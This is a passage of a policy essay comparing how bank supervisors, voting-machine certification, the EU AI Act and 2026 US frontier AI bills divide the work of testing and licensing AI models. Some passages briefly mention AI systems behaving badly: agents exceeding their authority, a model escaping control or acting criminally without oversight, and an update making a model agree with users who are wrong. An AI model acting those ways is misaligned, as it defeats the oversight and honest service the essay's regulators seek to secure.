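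These arguments are strongest where a model's errors cost the bank money. If a bank lends to people who can't repay, it will see the losses and have a strong reason to fix the model. But when it rejects someone who would have repaid, it loses a little profit and never finds out, while the applicant may lose a job because they couldn't buy a car. A bank's knowledge of its customers doesn't help it much in judging people it has never accepted. Bowman acknowledged that AI raises more substantial legal compliance challenges in credit decisions than in other uses.

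Banks also vary in how carefully they check their models. *One inventory, one lifecycle*, published by Moody's, reports that 67% of investment banks, 58% of retail banks and 52% of commercial banks called their model risk management mature in a survey by Moody's and Risk.net. "Mature" meant having a central inventory, risk tiers, independent validation and oversight, which are close to the basics of the 2011 guidance. The banks graded themselves, and Moody's sells risk models and advice to banks, so the true shares could well be lower.

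Examiners would have better evidence, but their findings on individual banks are confidential, and only their questions have been reported. In routine examinations, they have been asking banks to map their use of AI in lending and other high-risk areas and to explain their human oversight and "kill switches", according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. In June, supervisors were still mainly gathering information, not restricting particular uses. By October, they were also asking whether banks can audit an agent's decisions and stop it from exceeding its authority, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

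Meanwhile the agencies have made it harder for examiners to object. ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025) reports that the OCC stopped giving banks with less than $30 billion in assets negative feedback solely because of how often or how broadly they validate their models. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked the agencies to drop wider policies that raise the bar for criticising a bank, which she fears will obstruct oversight of threats that AI makes worse. Less paperwork is sensible for a small bank with a few simple models. But supervision has to make up for the lack of a public pass mark, and it can't do that if examiners have no grounds to object to a weak validation.

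### Models that a bank cannot inspect

Many banks buy their models, and the supplier may keep the code, the training data and the method secret. The agencies still expect the bank to understand how the model works, validate it and monitor its results. A bank can do some of this without access to those details, by running the model on its own past loans and comparing the scores with how those loans performed.

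It can also keep 2,000 old applications and resubmit them every month. If the model always gives the same score for the same application, any difference means the supplier has changed something. Changes are harder to detect in a generative system, because its answers vary even when the supplier has changed nothing. If a language model reads the payslips in those applications, a fall in accuracy from 98% to 97% would be barely distinguishable from chance variation. As Steptoe notes, the OCC recognises that validating such a system at a single point in time may not be enough.

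Testing from outside is less useful for explaining a refusal. The bank may have to rely on the reasons the supplier's software gives, and the supplier may in turn rely on another company's model. The bank has no contract with that company and may not know it is involved, but the OCC still holds the bank responsible. OCC examiners can ask whether the bank gets notice of changes, whether it can see the agents a supplier runs, and who pays when a model harms a customer, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026). A large bank can demand contract terms on these points, but a small one may have to accept the standard contract or go without the software.

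Federal banking agencies can examine some of the services that technology companies provide to banks. The credit unions' regulator lacks this authority, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has repeatedly asked Congress to grant it. Shared suppliers also create a risk that no single bank would notice. If ten lenders in a city use the same model and it wrongly rates people who are paid in cash as poor risks, all ten may reject them, but each lender would see only a few lost customers.

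The American Bankers Association has called for voluntary standards and certification for AI suppliers. On 24 November 2026, ABA Banking Journal reported that the FDIC and the Conference of State Bank Supervisors had endorsed a new nonprofit that will develop consensus standards for products sold to banks and ways to assess products against them. One thorough assessment could replace hundreds of weak ones and spare small banks work they can't do well. It could show that a credit model meets its specification, but each bank would still have to check whether the model works for its own applicants.

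## Laws that divide the work: voting machines, the EU AI Act and the US bills of 2026

American bank supervisors used guidance to set out their expectations for checking models, and they replaced that guidance in a single day in April 2026. A legislature can instead put the division of work into law, which makes it harder to abandon but also harder to update. Congress did this for voting machines in 2002, and the European Union did it for AI in 2024. By December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to do the same for the most advanced AI models.

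### Voting machines

The 2000 presidential election came down to a few hundred votes in Florida, where officials spent weeks arguing over half-punched holes in paper cards. Congress responded with the Help America Vote Act of 2002. It gave states money to replace old equipment and created a small agency, the Election Assistance Commission, to oversee the testing of new machines. The work goes through six steps:

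1. The director of NIST chairs a committee of 15 that drafts technical guidelines, and NIST's staff supply the research.
2. The commission takes public comments and votes on whether to adopt the guidelines.
3. NIST inspects private laboratories and recommends the competent ones. The commission accredits them, and must explain itself publicly if it chooses one that NIST did not recommend.
4. A manufacturer pays an accredited laboratory to test its machine against the guidelines.
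5. The commission reads the laboratory's report and decides whether to certify the machine. It can withdraw the certificate later.
6. Each state decides whether its counties must use certified machines. The guidelines are voluntary at federal level, but most states have made at least part of the federal programme compulsory.

NIST therefore shapes the test and checks the testers, but never passes or fails a machine.

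The Act sets a maximum error rate, which Congress took from federal standards already in force. In testing, a machine may misread no more than one in 500,000 ballot positions, the places where a voter could make a mark. By the zero-failure formula used for robotaxis, a laboratory needs about 1.5 million positions without an error to show with 95% confidence that a machine meets this limit. At 100 positions per ballot, that is 15,000 ballots, which a laboratory can scan without much trouble. The same standards set a stricter target of one error in 10 million, which would take about 300,000 ballots to confirm.

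This error rate excludes mistakes by voters. In Palm Beach County in 2000, the "butterfly" ballot listed candidates on both sides of a single column of holes, and thousands of people probably voted for someone they didn't support. A machine could have counted every ballot correctly. The guidelines now include usability requirements, but local officials still lay out the ballots, train the poll workers and test the machines before each election.

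The system's best-known weakness is the long time between revisions. The commission adopted its first guidelines in 2005. NIST's committee delivered a complete rewrite in 2007, but the commission never adopted it. From the end of 2010 until the end of 2014 the commission had too few members to vote, and for three of those years it had none. It approved a modest update in 2015 and a thorough revision, version 2.0, in 2021. No machine was certified to version 2.0 until 2025, and machines with older certificates can keep them.

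The delay came mostly from the commission that had to adopt the standard, since NIST's committee had a draft ready 14 years before version 2.0. A certificate also covers only one exact configuration of a machine. To install a security update, a manufacturer has to submit the change to a laboratory and get the commission's approval, though small changes can avoid a full retest. Counties may therefore keep using software with known flaws because that version is certified.

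Inspecting the laboratories has proved worthwhile. Ciber had tested many of the country's voting machines, and election officials relied on its tests. In 2006 the commission refused the company interim accreditation because it could not document that it had carried out all the required tests.

### The EU AI Act

A committee can write a detailed test for a voting machine because the machine has a single purpose. The EU's AI Act covers thousands of products with different purposes, and in most cases it leaves each system's purpose to be defined by the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name.

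The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are part of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Others are high-risk because of a use the Act lists, such as sorting job applicants, scoring borrowers or marking exams. The provider must state the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines to include the specific context and conditions of use.

Suppose a company sells software that marks school essays, and states its purpose as suggesting grades for essays in Dutch by pupils aged 15 to 18, with a teacher deciding the final grade. The company has to test the software against metrics and thresholds that it defined beforehand and that suit that purpose. Its instructions for use must give the level of accuracy, what could reduce it, and what the teacher has to do. The company might write that the software comes within one grade of experienced markers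 on 94% of essays, but does worse on essays of under 200 words.

The school, which the Act calls the deployer, must follow those instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and monitor how the software performs. If the school instead used a general chatbot to mark exams, the law could treat the school as the provider, with a provider's duties. This rule discourages organisations from using a general-purpose product for a high-risk job that nobody has tested it for.

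The Act doesn't specify whether 94% is enough. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and for most of the listed uses the provider assesses its own compliance. National authorities can challenge that assessment, usually once the product is on sale. The provider therefore chooses the pass mark, as an American bank does, but it must also tell its customers the accuracy figure.

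Article 15 also tells the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, working with organisations such as metrology (measurement science) and benchmarking authorities. This gives the EU's national measurement institutes a much weaker role than NIST has in voting machines. They have only the prospect of cooperation, whereas Congress directed NIST's director to chair a committee and inspect laboratories.

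Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are to supply most of the technical detail. Once the Commission has cited one of their standards in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities must assume it complies with the matching part of the law unless they can show otherwise. The Commission requested the standards in 2023, but the two bodies missed its April 2025 deadline. In October 2025 they agreed to let small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts and to skip a final vote in some cases, aiming to have the main standards available by the end of 2026. The first draft to go out for public comment, that same month, covered quality management, which concerns how a company organises its work rather than how to measure accuracy.

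The EU has delayed the Act's duties because the standards were not ready. Duties for the listed uses were due to begin in August 2026 but will now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products will start on 2 August 2028, the National Law Review reported in July 2026. The Commission had originally proposed that the duties start once the standards were ready, with those two dates as the latest possible. Companies complained, fairly, that nobody could tell them what evidence would count. But the delay leaves pupils and job applicants without the protection the Act promised for another 16 months. Companies that will have to comply also have experts on the standards committees, and a rule that postpones the duties whenever the standards are late gives those companies little reason to hurry.

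Under the EU AI Act, the Commission's AI Office directly supervises general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of such models have to evaluate them and reduce the risks. The Commission can test a model itself and, if other measures fail, order the developer to restrict or recall it. National authorities enforce the rules for high-risk uses. For banks, that authority is normally the financial supervisor.

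### Three proposals in Congress

The United States has no comparable law for general-purpose models. Under the June 2026 executive order, developers may choose whether to give the government early access. In September, the heads of the main AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures, including internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

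Three proposals would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
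| Stage in early December | Revision of a bill from July | Newly introduced | Discussion draft |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators placed inside the companies |
| Who sets the standard | The developer, within federal requirements for its safety plan | The regulator, which decides whether to approve a model | The government |
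| How the government could block a model | An emergency order | Refusing approval for release | Refusing release, or an emergency order |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would place its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Each of these developers would have to hire a licensed verifier, which would have access to the developer's unredacted records at any time.

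The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. On one natural reading, this standard is very permissive. Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits and might cause a $100 billion disaster. If the verifier compares expected values, the model passes as long as the chance of disaster is below 20%. Aviation regulators, by contrast, limit the probability of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour, however useful the aircraft is. A cautious verifier could read the standard more strictly, but it could then lose business to one that reads it loosely.

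A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full written one. Renewing a full order would require a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The hearing would give the developer a fair chance to object, but it would place a heavy burden of proof on a government that may have only a few worrying test results.

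Trahan released a summary of the revised bill on 19 November, but the full text was still unavailable ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The main change known so far is that the revision would let stronger state laws stand. The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, submit to audits or report incidents. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, wants a single national standard and estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. That estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about how much faster firms would adopt AI.

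Schiff introduced his bill only on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, so less is known about it. It would amount to a licensing system, because a developer could not release an advanced model without approval.

The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most direct role. Government evaluators would test models before a company released them or used them internally. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would also let CAISI, the testing centre now called CAISSI, require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight of their work. The Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most other provisions would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed the draft in March 2027, government evaluators might not begin work until September 2028.

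All of these proposals lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but committee chairs are already competing for jurisdiction over AI (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

### What they leave to NIST and the sectors

Legislators have changed their minds several times about NIST's role. Under the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, NIST's centre would have certified the verifiers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would also have authorised $100 million a year for the centre, about ten times its allocation. The July version gave the licensing job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security instead.

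Moving the job out of the centre follows the pattern for voting machines, but Congress wrote a much more detailed law for those. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, points out that the July bill establishes the new office in one line of its definitions and then relies on it for several sets of regulations. Senator Maria Cantwell's plan, announced in October, would give NIST a role again, writing risk-based standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

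Sector regulators would keep most of their present work. The July version of the FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon, serious criminal conduct by the model without human oversight, or an escape from control. If a model gave fatal advice to one patient in each of 60 hospitals, the deaths would not meet this definition, because they would be separate incidents and bad advice is not one of the three listed categories. The FDA would have to deal with that case if the product counted as a medical device. Bank supervisors and fair-lending law would cover a lender that used the same model to turn away thousands of good borrowers.

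### The case for a central regulator

Supporters of a central regulator mostly begin with developers' incentives. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups urged senators to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding standards. Schiff sees "too much of a collective action problem" for voluntary promises to last (MeriTalk, *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). A company that takes three extra months for safety tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, so even a company that wants stricter tests has reason to skip them unless its rivals must run them too.

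Bernie Sanders's bill would go furthest, creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence, halting advanced AI development until regulators had set safety requirements, and permanently banning superintelligence. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that regulators would need an enforceable definition of superintelligence. They would have to decide which abilities count, how to test them and how many a model may have before it is illegal. NIST could help with the tests, but not with deciding how many abilities to allow.

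A good objection to all these plans is that a regulator can enforce only what it can measure. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* opposes simply funding CAISI to test the models "because the tests don't exist yet", and argues that nobody can say how much testing is enough to call a system safe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a testing requirement binds "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If the centre has staff to examine five models a year and companies release 20, it must either delay the other 15 or let them be released untested.

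These are reasons to build capacity before relying on a licence, but they don't show that a licence is a bad idea. Letting companies release these models without any agreed test, as the government already does, is also a decision made without good measurements.

### Private verifiers or government evaluators

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act hope that private verifiers will develop the missing tests. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, would rather license verifiers than write technical standards into law, because best practice will change. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes such verifiers, wants them to compete and be held accountable for real-world outcomes. "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won’t work," he says in comments published by Capitol Releases. The voting guidelines illustrate this problem, since Congress wrote an error rate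 into law by reference to the 2002 standards, and only Congress can update it as the technology changes.

They support him less on competition. Voting machines come from a handful of manufacturers, and in recent years only two accredited laboratories have tested them. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five American companies that make frontier models. A verifier with two clients would lose about half its income if one left, which could make it reluctant to report bad news. The institute suggests that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent in a market this small. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes that the government do the assessments first and hand them over gradually if a healthy private market develops.

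That order seems more sensible. A government team that had tested several models would know what a competent assessment looks like and could use that knowledge to license private firms. NIST was in a similar position with voting laboratories because it had decades of experience accrediting testers, but nobody has that experience with verifiers of frontier models.

Someone must be able to act on test results, whoever does the testing. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). She and her co-authors also warn in a paper that proposals focused on catastrophe may miss harms to civil rights.

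### The case for sector regulators

A bipartisan House task force on AI recommended in December 2024 that Congress rely mainly on existing agencies, each in its own field. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired it, later introduced the July version of the FRONTIER Act with Trahan, so he evidently thinks sector regulators need some central help with the most advanced models.

There are good reasons for the task force's position. The FDA knows that misreading a glucose value of 160 as 116 could lead to the wrong insulin instruction, and EASA knows that two camera networks trained on the same data may misplace the same runway. A central AI agency would have to hire people who know such things, or ask the agencies that already employ them. Sector regulators can also limit how people use a system, whereas someone who tests a model at its developer's office often doesn't know where it will be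 used.

The obvious weakness of dividing the work by sector is that a general-purpose model can end up with no single regulator responsible for it. Suppose a developer's update makes a model more likely to agree with users when they are wrong. A diabetes app, a bank's help desk and an aircraft mechanic's assistant could all get worse on the same day. Their regulators would see three seemingly unrelated problems, and none of the three regulators has clear authority over the developer.

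Regulators working separately might miss errors caused by a model update. Suppose the update causes one serious error in every 10,000 conversations, and ten regulators each review 3,000 conversations in their own field. Each regulator has about a 26% chance of finding an error. If they pooled their records, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one and would be more likely to recognise that the errors had a common cause. A central body could collect incident reports and trace faults back to the model without deciding which insulin doses or loan refusals are acceptable.

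The EU AI Act divides the work in a similar way, making the AI Office responsible for models and other authorities responsible for most uses. It is too early to say how well the two parts work together, because most of the duties on high-risk uses don't apply yet.

### The case for voluntary standards

President Trump has encouraged "self-policing" and called the industry's safety commitments morally binding. But the White House's Super Intelligence Force, the AI task force he announced in October, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

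Speed is the best argument for keeping evaluation methods voluntary. The commission took 16 years to get from its first voting guidelines to a thorough revision, and the EU had to postpone the AI Act's main duties because the standards weren't ready. NIST went from announcing its benchmark guide to helping shape international advice in about six months, without needing a change in the law. A company can also try a voluntary method and report that it doesn't work without admitting to a violation.

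Voluntary methods work best when the user suffers the consequences of getting them wrong, as a factory owner does when a machine keeps breaking down. A cyberattack mostly harms other people. In her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs argues that "no industry gets to police itself". Even developers want the government involved in some of the work. OpenAI argues in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that no private firm can match the government's access to classified intelligence or its expertise in weapons defence. A government can offer that expertise without requiring anyone to use it, as NIST's centre does now. The disagreement is about what happens when a developer declines the help or ignores the result.

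### What a licence would cost NIST

Companies now cooperate with NIST, sending it face recognition algorithms and language models, because a good score helps them and they can keep selling their product after a bad one. If a model worth billions of dollars had to pass NIST's test before going on sale, companies would try harder to predict the questions and would bring in lawyers to argue about the margin of error. They would also have less reason to tell NIST about a weakness it had missed.

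NIST has some experience of tests with this much at stake. When federal agencies use encryption to protect sensitive information, they must choose products certified by a programme that NIST runs with its Canadian counterpart. Accredited private laboratories test the products, and NIST's staff review the results. The programme has run since 1995, so such a role need not ruin a measurement laboratory. But frontier developers would find its queues intolerable, because products often wait more than a year, by which time the manufacturer may have a newer version.

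NIST's reputation is also easier to damage than to repair. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the National Security Agency had planted a weakness in a random number generator that NIST had published as a standard. NIST told people to stop using the generator and later withdrew it, but cryptographers went on questioning other NIST standards for years. If people had similar suspicions about a model licence, for instance that the White House had asked for a lenient test for an American company, they would probably come to doubt NIST's work on benchmarks and face recognition too.

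Congress reduced this danger for voting machines by giving the final decision to a separate commission. When President Trump wanted the guidelines changed in March 2025 so that most machines would stop counting votes from barcodes, he addressed his order to the commission. The same arrangement could work for frontier models if NIST developed the methods and checked the testers while another office granted or refused approval. That office would need enough staff, a deadline for considering each new method, and a rule for what happens when its leadership posts are empty. Without such a rule, four years of vacancies like the voting commission's would leave developers either unable to release a model or free to release any model, depending on how Congress had written the law.
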